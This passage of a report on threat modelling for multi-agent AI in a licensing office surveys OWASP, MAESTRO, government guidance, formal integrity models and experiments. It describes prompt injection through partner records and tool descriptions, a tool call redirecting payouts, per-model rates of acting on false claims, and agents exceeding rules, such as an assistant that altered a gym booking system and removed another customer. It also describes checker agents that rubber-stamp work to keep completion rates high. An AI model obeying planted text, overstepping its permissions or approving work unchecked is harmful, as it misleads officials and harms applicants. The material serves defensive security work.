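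The choice of headings is also a matter of judgement. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's separate scoring system for agent risks, also covers ten risks, but not the same ten. It has a heading for agents whose actions nobody can trace, which corresponds to the waste office's sixth assumption, but no heading for unexpected code execution. A team that treated either list as complete would miss something the other includes.

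### MAESTRO's seven layers

OWASP's multi-agent guide organises its analysis with MAESTRO, a framework that Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in 2025. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations, meaning how agents store and find information
3. agent frameworks, the software that runs the agents' loops and passes their messages
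4. deployment infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance, which runs through all the other layers
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that arise between layers.

At the data operations layer, for example, the waste office's diagram has an arrow from the shared register back to the office's own agents, as though they read the register directly. In practice, software often copies records into a search index. The index may be a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. An analyst working through this layer would ask where the index is, who can write to it and how often it refreshes.

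The answers could reveal problems that the original diagram does not show. If the office corrects the haulier's false entry in the register but the index refreshes only once a week, agents could keep reading the false entry for up to seven days. An administrator without access to the register may still be able to edit the index, and a search for one firm may return the record of another with a similar name. The team should add the index to the diagram and test it by correcting a marked entry in the dummy register, then checking whether any agent can still retrieve the old version.

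However, MAESTRO divides a system into layers by technology, while the waste office's hardest problems lie between organisations. If each of its three partners also runs agents, the federation has four systems with seven layers each. The office can inspect its own seven layers but not the other 21. It sees all of a partner's layers as one part of the agent ecosystem, so a team that gives every layer equal time may spend too little on the partners.

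### The joint government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the main intergovernmental text. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Australian page is dated 1 May 2026. The document contains no incident counts or test results, and its scenarios are hypothetical, though the agencies may know of attacks that they cannot publish.

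The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In their example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits that access and can approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Design and configuration risks include checking a permission once at start-up and relying on that result afterwards. The waste office would make a similar mistake if its recorder checked that an official had approved a case but not whether the case had changed since.

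Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way or follow hostile requests. The agencies describe a software-update agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider added that request to a routine instruction. Structural risks come from the connections between components, as when one agent outputs a fabricated result and later agents use it as fact. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment or record and scattered logs make it hard to tell which one caused it. The haulier's attack would belong to the last three groups, so a team that assigned each group to a different analyst could easily analyse it in pieces.

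The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend their access in stages. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. Deciding who may haul hazardous waste is not low-risk, and even sorting the incoming papers gives an agent access to firms' tax details. Yet the same document recommends that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. An institution could read this as permission to use agents for such work, but it seems safer to treat these controls as a backup, for instance where a low-risk task unexpectedly leads to a high-risk one.

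Agreement among agents also offers less protection when they share a model or evidence. The agencies recommend redundant agents that check one another's outputs, but they don't add that these agents should use different models or different evidence. The waste office's gate 2 would technically meet the recommendation even though it uses the same model and summary as the assessment agent. The agencies' recommendation to confirm critical facts against multiple sources would help more, because it could also expose a false record from a dishonest partner.

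Other recommendations assume that one organisation controls every agent. They include a registry of all authorised agents, unified logs of the messages between agents, and a central service that decides on each request. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, an office could build all three itself. In a federation, the waste office would have to turn the advice into terms of the members' agreement, such as which events each member logs, how long it keeps the logs and how quickly it hands them over after an incident.

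The agencies consider component-by-component analysis insufficient for agents. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), its security version STPA-Sec, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. STPA comes from safety engineering and treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst first names the losses to avoid, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a loss. The controller might fail to take the action, take it when it is unsafe, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these failures.

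At the waste office, one control action is the official's approval of a grant, which is unsafe while the neighbour's revocation is in force. A competent official might still approve the grant because everything they learn about the revocation comes through the intake agent. The analysis therefore leads to the seventh assumption, about independent evidence, even if nobody has thought of a planted sentence. It also covers mistakes by the intake agent, and showing the official the original notice helps in both cases. This is a good argument for the method, although the agencies cite no trial of it on agent systems.

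### Do agents need threat classes of their own?

The agencies want organisations to handle agents "within established cyber security frameworks" rather than as a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary servers, log in with credentials and write to databases, so many attacks on them use familiar methods. An attacker who steals the recorder's key can write to the register whether or not a language model is involved. Institutions already know how to limit access, keep logs and respond to incidents. A separate AI team might also miss an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with the misuse of an agent's tools.

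A small incident from August 2026 supports the agencies' view. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym-booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian agency used the case to illustrate unintended agent behaviour, but the booking system let one customer's assistant change another customer's place, which an ordinary permission check would probably have prevented.

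The opposing view is that familiar methods assume conditions that agents don't meet. Nguyen and colleagues name four of these conditions: software follows a predictable path, trust boundaries are fixed, each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, and reviewers can identify hostile input. At the waste office, the intake agent may summarise the same record differently on two days. Last year's entries influence this year's decisions, and the haulier's planted text looks like part of a normal explanation. Limiting each agent's permissions wouldn't stop the haulier, because no component exceeds its permissions.

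Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 threat classes and judge that OWASP's guide omits ten of them and covers the other seven only in part. In one class, a planning agent forces a task through despite objections from the agent that checks it. In another, a checking agent always accepts another agent's work because this keeps the task completion rate high. In a third, an agent reads messages from several others and confuses who wrote what.

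They also include harm caused by a defence, such as when a security filter rewrites a message and drops an important detail. At the waste office, such a filter might delete a court's order to suspend a revocation, and the office would then refuse an honest firm. A team that asked only how attackers get in would be unlikely to notice this risk.

The proposal gives a busy team little help in deciding which threats to address first. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt deliberately try to predict attacks from what is possible, without waiting for incidents, so their list places misconfigured permissions, which any institution might have, beside models with hidden circuits for exchanging secret signals. The hidden circuits may deserve research, but a licensing office with a week for threat modelling should start with the permissions.

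The agencies' guidance and OWASP's overlap in practice. The agencies tell organisations to use OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for threat modelling. They also acknowledge that existing frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP, in turn, relies heavily on established controls, such as minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and signed messages. An institution can therefore keep agents within its normal security process and use the agent-specific lists for extra questions.

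Some disagreement remains over whether the new classes need new controls, but several seem not to. For example, an orchestrator that resubmits a draft until gate 2 accepts it is a separation-of-duties problem, and a fixed limit on resubmissions would help. The case for new classes is stronger when the failure is in how a model interprets text. Permissions can restrict what an agent does after it mistakes an applicant's sentence for an official's, but they don't prevent the mistake.

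### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover these threats. They wrote their study in response to the US government's request for information on agent security. They compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidates. The final catalogue has 193 main threats in nine categories, and the team scored sixteen frameworks against it on a three-point scale.

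OWASP's agentic material had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led for development and operation. The sixteen frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340, both below the average of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum to expect. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

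Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that no framework covers a majority of any single category, so OWASP's headline figure of 65.3% is unlikely to be the share of threats it covers well. It could instead be a share of the available points, which would fit both results. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, an average score of 1.96 gives 1.96 ÷ 3 ≈ 65.3%. A framework that addressed none of the threats would then still score 33%, and OWASP's average would fall just short of the expected minimum.

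The descriptions of individual frameworks are more useful to a public body than the ranking. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework, for example, gives auditors questions about traceability and human supervision, but Nguyen and colleagues find no specific technical controls in it. An auditor could use it to ask whether the waste office can trace a bad entry, but the office would have to look elsewhere for how to do it. The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data security calls for signed, unalterable records of where data came from. This would help with the sixth assumption, but the guidance concerns datasets and doesn't cover attacks on running agents.

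Nguyen and colleagues' own catalogue is uneven. One entry concerns approval systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody responds in time. An attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and it would take effect before anyone saw it on Monday. The waste office could check for this in minutes. Other entries describe standard infrastructure attacks, such as a compromised certificate authority, and add only that the attack would affect several agents at once. These entries weaken the claim that every threat in the catalogue is distinct. They also mean that a framework can lose points for omitting attacks that an institution's existing security standards already address.

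The way the team built the catalogue may also favour some frameworks. A language model draws on published security writing, including OWASP's guides, so its list may resemble theirs. One expert reviewer can remove implausible threats but is less likely to notice what the model left out. A second team with a different model and reviewers from public administration might well produce a different catalogue and ranking.

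Even a perfect catalogue would measure only what the frameworks contain. A document that mentions every threat can still be too long or too vague for a team to use, and a short checklist may lead a team to the most important flaw. Testing how well a framework works in practice requires an experiment in which comparable teams examine the same system with and without it. Researchers would count the real flaws each team finds, its false alarms and the hours it works. Nguyen and colleagues scored documents but did not run such an experiment. The experiment on two versions of STRIDE gives reason not to assume that the framework that looks better suited will work better.

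An experiment with agents would be harder still, because researchers would need a reliable way to decide which reported flaws are real. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current security tests for agents reproduce only part of real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. They conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An institution could still run a small version on its dummy system by planting known flaws and giving only one of two teams the OWASP list. The result would show whether the list helps its staff find the kinds of flaws it planted, but not whether it helps them find flaws that nobody thought to plant.

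## Formal models of integrity, authority and proof

A threat list can only suggest where to look for problems. A formal model describes a system precisely enough to prove that certain things can't happen in it, as long as stated conditions hold. The waste office's first assumption is that a validly signed claim is true. Formal models help show which part of that assumption good design can guarantee and which part the office has to take on trust.

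### Rules older than language models

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, working on secure computers for the US military, studied how to prevent data from being sabotaged rather than leaked. His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. Under its best-known rule, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it, so low-integrity data cannot alter high-integrity data. A looser version, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

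The shared register might have level 3, partners' records level 2 and applicants' own text level 1. The remarks field in the neighbouring authority's record would then belong at level 1, because it contains the haulier's words, even though the authority signed the record. Under the low-water mark, the intake agent drops to level 1 when it reads that field, and the assessment agent drops to level 1 when it reads the summary. Neither can then change the register. This blocks the haulier's attack but also every honest application, because a licence decision always depends on something the applicant wrote. The office would need a step that raises data from a low level to a high one, and its security would then depend largely on that step.

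In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a way to control such a step, drawing on accounting practices. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, which take the data from one valid state to another. A procedure that accepts outside data must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The model also requires separation of duties, so that no single person can carry out every part of a sensitive change.

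At the waste office, the commit should be a well-formed transaction. The recorder would accept a case number, a decision, an expiry date and an official's approval. It would check that these are consistent, then write the register entry and the log line together or write neither. Under separation of duties, the official who approves licences could not also change the recorder's checks.

Clark and Wilson recognised that a computer can check whether records are consistent with each other but not whether they match the physical stock. They relied on separation of duties to keep records accurate, since several people would have to collude to record goods that never arrived. Assigning those duties to two copies of one language model doesn't give the same protection, because the copies can fail together without colluding.

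### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

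Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using for a particular write. The company first tried adding a command that let the compiler choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

The waste office's assessment agent has the same problem when it looks up tax records. It uses the office's login, which gives access to every firm's file, while working on a case that an applicant partly wrote. If the applicant's text contains a competitor's reference number, the agent may open the competitor's file and quote its debts in a note. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The office could attach to each case a token for that applicant's tax record and take the general login away from the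 agent. The agent then couldn't open a competitor's file, even if the applicant's text included the reference number.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what inputs can influence what outputs. Both ideas matter for agents because a capability limits what an agent can reach, but hostile text can still influence what the agent writes where it is allowed to write. At the waste office, for example, the haulier's text did all its damage inside the haulier's own case.

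Agent software often leaves the older gap open as well. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent is allowed to make a particular call with particular values. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's standard software carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, a gate Mellafe Zuvic built from fixed code, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved in advance.

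ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking language model that was told the reason for each refusal. In an earlier version, however, the special value "not a number" passed the check that compared each payment with a ceiling. This bug shows that fixed code can give a wrong answer even though it gives the same answer every time.

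The gate's designer ran these tests with a limited budget, so they don't show that a determined attacker would fail. The design also requires that no model output reaches the approved list. If an agent could add accounts to the list, planted text could make the agent approve the attacker's account and then pay it.

### Separate graphs for sending, authorising and executing

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, apply several of these ideas to multi-agent systems. They describe a system with three structures:

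- The communication graph shows which agents and services can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, every set of signers whose joint approval is enough. (A hypergraph is a graph in which one edge can join any number of points, so here each edge is one sufficient set.)
- The execution graph shows who can request the action, and whether the tool checks a proof of approval before carrying it out.

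At the waste office, the intake agent appears in the communication graph because it can send a summary to the assessment agent, but it has no signing authority. The official can authorise a grant but cannot write to the register. The software that passes a finished case to the recorder can request the write but not approve it. A single data flow diagram would show all of these relationships as arrows, and a reader could easily mistake the ability to deliver a message for the authority to decide.

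The tool accepts a request only if the proof π passes this rule:

Verify(π) = 1 if Bind(π) and Fresh(π) hold and some qualified set Q is contained in S(π); otherwise 0.

S(π) is the set of distinct signers whose signatures the tool has authenticated, so two signatures from one person count once. Bind checks that they signed this claim about this version of the object for this action. Fresh checks that the approval falls within its permitted time.

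Binding would protect the waste office's fourth assumption, that the recorder writes exactly what the official approved. If the official approves version 7 of a case and somebody then changes the expiry date, the recorder receives version 8 and refuses it. Freshness stops anyone from reusing last year's approval, but it doesn't show that the facts are still current. If the neighbour revokes the haulier's licence an hour after the official signs, the approval may still be fresh.

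### The authority cut

The authority cut is the smallest number of independent signers an attacker must compromise to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. Zhu and colleagues define it for an action x as the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all qualified sets Q for x.

If official A can approve a licence alone, the only qualified set is {A}, and κ = 1. If approval needs signatures from any two of officials A, B and C, the qualified sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and κ = min(2, 2, 2) = 2. If the office then adds an emergency rule that lets its director, D, sign alone, the sets become {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {D}, and κ falls to min(2, 2, 2, 1) = 1, even if the director never uses the rule.

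The calculation assumes that each signer controls a separate credential. Suppose A and B both sign with one key, K, stored on an office server. An attacker who steals K can produce both signatures, even though the rule seems to require compromising two signers. Zhu and colleagues say that shared credentials invalidate the bound. A red team can get a more realistic count by replacing each official with the credential behind the signature, so that {A, B} becomes {K}, which has size 1. It should also count an administrator who can reset all three officials' passwords as a set of size 1.

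The bound also assumes that honest signers don't approve unsupported false claims. The haulier's attack violates this assumption without compromising anybody, because an honest official signs after relying on a false summary. Requiring two of three officials to sign would raise the cut to 2, but if they all read the same summary, the haulier could still succeed without compromising any of them. The authority cut is therefore meaningful only if officials also see evidence from sources other than the agents, which is the seventh assumption.

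### What Zhu and colleagues' experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested the three structures in separate experiments on invented tasks, such as deciding whether to pay an expense claim. Each task had two versions, and the claim was true in one and false in the other. Both versions looked the same to the agent, so it couldn't work out whether the claim was true. The experiments therefore measure how far agents rely on a claim, not how well they detect lies.

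The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though some experiments used fewer. The table combines two experiments with different tasks. The first two result columns cover false claims with an invalid proof. The last two cover false claims without a tool-side check, first unsigned and then with a verified source identity shown to the model.

| Model | Requested the action, invalid proof | Committed, invalid proof | Chose the action, unsigned claim | Chose the action, identity shown |
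|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% | No completed test | No completed test |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The invalid-proof experiment used 48 tasks and gave 240 cases for each model. No request could lead to a commit, because every request had to pass through a gate of fixed code that rejects invalid proofs. The request rates are therefore more informative. An office that replaced one model with another could go from almost no improper requests to one in two, and it would see no change in its register. It would notice only if it logged the requests that the gate refused. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an authoritative account of the case, and it always chose a safe next step. This suggests that a refusal should come with the correct facts, although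 the experiment didn't test a refusal without them for comparison.

Telling a model who made a claim had no consistent effect. When a claim came with a verified identity, Nemotron stopped acting on false claims, but it also stopped acting on true ones, down from 56.7%. It became less likely to act without getting better at telling true from false. With metadata that gave no authority, Nemotron chose the action in 83.3% of cases, whether the claim was true or false. An earlier experiment with 24 tasks combined the verified identity with delegated authority, which made Claude and Nemotron 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more likely to act on false claims, with similar increases for true ones. Institutions therefore can't rely on a label in the text to make an agent appropriately careful.

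Models also detected few defects in the proofs themselves. Of ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an old proof made at least three models much less likely to request the action. The reductions were 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but 3.3 for Llama. A model can read an old date in the text, but only the tool can check for a cryptographic fault.

The evidence on authorisation is thinner. One experiment produced valid results only for Claude and Nemotron. Under a single-signer rule, Claude never proposed acting on a false claim when no signer was compromised, but did so in 40% of cases when one was. Under a two-of-three rule with two compromised signers, the rate was 3.3%, but Claude also acted on just 0.8% of true claims. An office with that arrangement would be safe mainly because it would rarely act. Nemotron proposed acting on false claims in 40% to 50%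 of cases even with no compromised signer. The authority cut limits which false proofs an attacker can build, but has no direct effect on what a model proposes.

A newer experiment on the cut has results only from Llama, with 80 tasks and 960 calls. The tool committed no false claims when the number of compromised signers was below the cut, and all of them when it was at the cut. The theory predicts this because the gate can't distinguish a false claim with enough valid signatures from a true one. Zhu and colleagues left out Claude and Nemotron because their pilot runs failed checks on expected behaviour, but acknowledge that these checks excluded well-formed but cautious answers. The result confirms that the mechanism works with one cooperative model, but doesn't show how other models would behave.

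In the experiments on message routes, large differences between routes appeared only when agents along the way could rewrite the message. A large difference meant at least 10 points with a confidence interval excluding zero, and none of 27 comparisons met that threshold when the final message was fixed. When agents could rewrite the message, switching from one route to another under one signing rule reduced committed false actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, but increased them by 6.7 for Llama and left Nemotron unchanged. No large effect recurred in three models. A red team at the waste office should therefore save the actual summary that reaches the assessment agent, because changing the route between the agents may also change the wording.

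Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the whole chain from message to commit, but discarded the experiment after finding badly formed messages from the forwarding agents. Their results cover each boundary separately, on synthetic tasks, and do not measure how often such failures happen in a working institution.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A gate before the commit protects the register, but an agent can do harm earlier, for example by sending a competitor's tax details to an applicant. Training a model to ignore hostile text does not guarantee that it will. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Several designs therefore limit what the model can affect, on the assumption that some text will deceive it.

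The simplest design is the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design, develops this idea. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside documents. A second model extracts values from the documents, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. A stranger's letter can still supply a wrong date, but it can't add a step that sends the stranger a file. The design is less flexible as a result, because it can't easily handle a document that requires an unplanned step.

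Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a design that lets the agent plan as it goes. Each piece of data has a taint label, a mark of origin that travels with it through every later step. In the simplest version data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two records also combines their lists:

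{tax office} ∪ {neighbour, applicant} = {tax office, neighbour, applicant}

At the waste office, a summary of both records would keep this label when it reached the assessment agent, so the haulier's text could no longer be mistaken for the office's own. Before any action with real consequences, fixed code checks the labels on the decision to act and on the values involved. A strict policy requires the decision and all the values to be trusted. A looser policy for e-mail might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

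With labels alone, one outside letter would make the rest of the conversation untrusted, and work would soon stop, much as it does under Biba's low-water mark. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables and showing the planning model only their names. If the planner needs information from the contents, it queries an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

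FIDES can also account for how much information the answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence an important action even though it comes from untrusted text. This is a sensible way to stop an attacker from dictating the text of an e-mail. It protects a licence much less well, because the haulier needs to change only one bit, the answer to whether a revocation is in force.

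Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Forwarding a partner's record to an official meets this definition, but granting or refusing a licence does not, because the right action depends on what the record says. The office can therefore get strong protection for routine handling, but licensing decisions need trusted structured fields or an official who reads the original evidence.

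FIDES, when given suitable policies, stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and attacks. Every design in the comparison, including FIDES, let practical attacks through when policy checks were off. When both had the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Its added mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3% when the checks were off. These results show that strict checks interfere with fewer tasks when data is hidden selectively, but they don't include a comparison between a fully protected FIDES and an unprotected agent. Both models are also from 2024, so an office would have to measure the effect on task completion again with its own tasks.

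Work from 2026 relaxes some restrictions and examines the guarantees more closely. Under *Language-Based Agent Control*, an agent that handles outside text may use tools, but once it has read untrusted data, the agent's label stops it from writing to anything that requires higher integrity. For example, an intake agent could look up a firm's registration number and then read the firm's letter, but after reading the letter it couldn't write to the decision field.

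*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing agents and their conversations, points out a limit in how FIDES protects confidential data. FIDES tracks data that an agent passes from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the waste office asks a court for documents only when the neighbour has reported a revocation. The court's clerk can then infer from the request alone that a revocation exists. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would essentially forbid an agent from making publicly visible changes after it had read anything confidential.

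### A valid proof of a false statement

These designs can show where a statement came from and restrict what it affects. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows that a false statement can still do damage when the system has correctly recorded its origin. In the paper's experiment, an agent chooses between two software packages. The publisher of one package falsely writes in its description that the other is no longer under development. The description contains no instruction, and the publisher uses its own account.

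The attack succeeded in all 72 test cases without a defence, in all 72 when the agent was told who had made each statement, and in 69 when a valid signature was attached. Across thirteen further agents, its success rate averaged 50.7% and ranged from zero to almost 100%. Louck and colleagues argue that CaMeL's labels wouldn't catch this attack because the text does come from a lawful source.

One defence is to check standing, meaning whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about that subject. For example, a publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package dead. The check depends only on who made the claim and whom it concerns, so it can be applied without knowing whether the claim is true. When used to decide which entries to act on, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

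The waste office would need a stricter rule, since the version Louck and colleagues tested lets parties make claims about themselves. It could allow only the neighbouring authority to report the status of a licence it issued. The haulier's statement that the revocation no longer applies would then have no standing, even if it appeared in the authority's record, as long as the record still showed which words came from the haulier. But a dishonest neighbouring authority could still lie about a revocation and pass the check, because it has full standing to report on its own licences.

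Stronger cryptography leaves the same gap. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one agent proves that a private number satisfies a rule without revealing the number. The waste office could use it to confirm that a firm owes no more than 5,000 in tax without learning the exact amount.

The tax office would first make a commitment to the debt v, which hides the number and prevents the office from changing it later. The tax office would then prove that both v and 5,000 − v lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. For a debt of 3,000, the two numbers are 3,000 and 2,000, and the proof succeeds. For a debt of 7,000, the second number is −2,000, so the tax office can't produce a valid proof. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a proof for a number of this size took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

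However, the proof is about whatever number the tax office put in the envelope. If the firm owes 40,000 and a dishonest clerk enters 400, the proof is valid but the waste office learns something false. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The proof binds a statement to the committed value, but not to the official record the value is supposed to come from.

A secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that can certify which program it is running, could narrow the gap. In Gopalakrishna's design, the certificate refers to the commitment and the proof refers to the certificate, so an attacker can't replace one without invalidating the other. The waste office would know that an approved program had produced the commitment. Gopalakrishna tested the design only with a mock certifying authority whose secret anyone could derive. The test shows that the steps work together but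 gives no evidence that the design is secure on real hardware.

Even real hardware would certify the program but not its input, so the enclave would also need an encrypted connection directly to the tax office's database. The proof would still show only what the database contains. If an inspector took a bribe, or a clerk merged the files of two firms with similar names, the official number would be false.

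This kind of proof works for a debt ceiling, which is arithmetic, but not for some of the office's judgements, such as whether a past spill was serious enough to refuse a licence. If a language model made that judgement, proving that the model ran correctly would not show that the judgement was sound. The proof would also take time to produce. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

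The first assumption therefore doesn't always hold, and the office has to look for evidence outside the signed claim. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the source, its authority and, independently, the facts, though they didn't test the combination. The office could adapt the authority cut by counting sources instead of signers. If it relies only on the neighbour's statement that no revocation is in force, one dishonest source is enough to mislead it. If it also requires confirmation from the court that heard the case, two sources would have to be dishonest, unless the court copied its information from the neighbour. For a firm's tax debt there may be only one source. The office then has to record its reliance on that source as an accepted risk and make sure it can suspend a licence quickly if the source is wrong.

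## Experiments on hostile inputs from federation partners

The waste office's second assumption is that its agents treat received documents as data. Formal designs can limit the damage when an agent instead follows a stranger's instruction in a document. Only experiments can show how often agents do this, and the results vary widely with the model, the wording of the hostile text and how it reaches the agent.

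### What partners send

A federation delivers four kinds of input. The examples in the table are invented.

| Input | Example at the waste office | What an attacker could put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A court judgment, or an applicant's letter that a partner forwards | Sentences addressed to a language model, including text that a person can't see on the page |
| Structured fields | Licence number, status code, expiry date, remarks | A false value, a sentence in a text field, or an extra field that nobody agreed on |
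| Tool and agent descriptions | The company register's explanation of its search tool | Wording that makes agents choose the wrong tool or misuse the right one |
| Messages from partner agents | A reply from the tax office's agent to a question about a firm | A request the partner has no right to make, or an instruction its agent picked up elsewhere |

Tool descriptions are the easiest of these inputs to overlook. A partner that offers a tool also supplies a short description of what it does and when to use it. The office's agents read this description to choose tools, so it can influence every case even if no staff member reads it. The partner can also change the description after the office has approved the tool.

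### Impersonation, planted instructions and mismatched meanings

Suppose a record arrives about the haulier whose licence the neighbouring authority revoked. It could mislead the office in three ways:

- Impersonation: someone posing as the neighbouring authority sent the record.
- Planted instructions: the authority sent the record, but it contains text from the haulier that tells agents what to do.
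- Mismatched meaning: the authority sent an honest record with the status "closed", which in its own system means that the revocation is final. The office's agent takes it to mean that the problem has gone away.

Each failure needs its own remedy. A signature check can detect the impostor, but it passes the other two records. A filter for hostile text won't flag the word "closed". An outright lie by a genuine partner is a separate problem because it breaks the first assumption, that a validly signed claim is true.

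Impersonation is easier between organisations than inside one. Ko and colleagues point out that organisations often have no shared identity authority, so their agents can't readily check who they are dealing with.

Planted instructions are harder to define, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request or an attack depending on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a 2026 paper, ranks sources of instructions by privilege, with the system's standing instructions at the top and tool results at the bottom. A partner's record would usually arrive as a tool result. But the ranking alone doesn't determine how an agent should handle a court order, which the office is obliged to act on.

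*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers a more useful test. A user asks an assistant to order the ingredients for an online recipe. The recipe may legitimately determine what the assistant buys, but text on the page must not determine which payment card it uses, because only the user can decide that. Similarly, a court's order may determine whether the waste office suspends a licence, but it must not determine which of the office's checks apply.

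### One order with two meanings

Reid and colleagues illustrate mismatched meaning with an order for coffee. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a structured record with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. The record is in the agreed format and each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so neither side notices the mismatch until the coffee fails to arrive. The same can happen with words such as "deadline" or "authorised".

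Mismatched date formats give some warning, unlike mismatched quantities and status codes. If one partner writes the day first and another reads the month first, 221 of the 365 dates in a year are impossible, because the supposed month is 13 or higher. Another 12, such as 5 May, read the same either way. The remaining 132, about 36%, are read as a different date without an error. Fixed code would reject the impossible dates, and staff would soon find the cause. A language model would probably read 25-07-2026 correctly without comment, so staff would lose that warning while the 132 ambiguous dates stayed ambiguous.

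An attacker can exploit a mismatch without writing any hostile text. Reid and colleagues report that OWASP's taxonomy lists this as a possible line of attack. For example, a haulier who learns how the office reads "closed" only has to wait until the neighbour closes the case and then apply.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the federation's agreement define the important terms and name an authoritative reading for disputes, and that members test their systems together. The waste office can't find these mismatches alone, because its tests will use its own reading. In a simple joint test, each partner would supply twenty old records and what it did about each one. The office could then compare those actions with what its agents would have done.

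### Fourteen attacks on six agents

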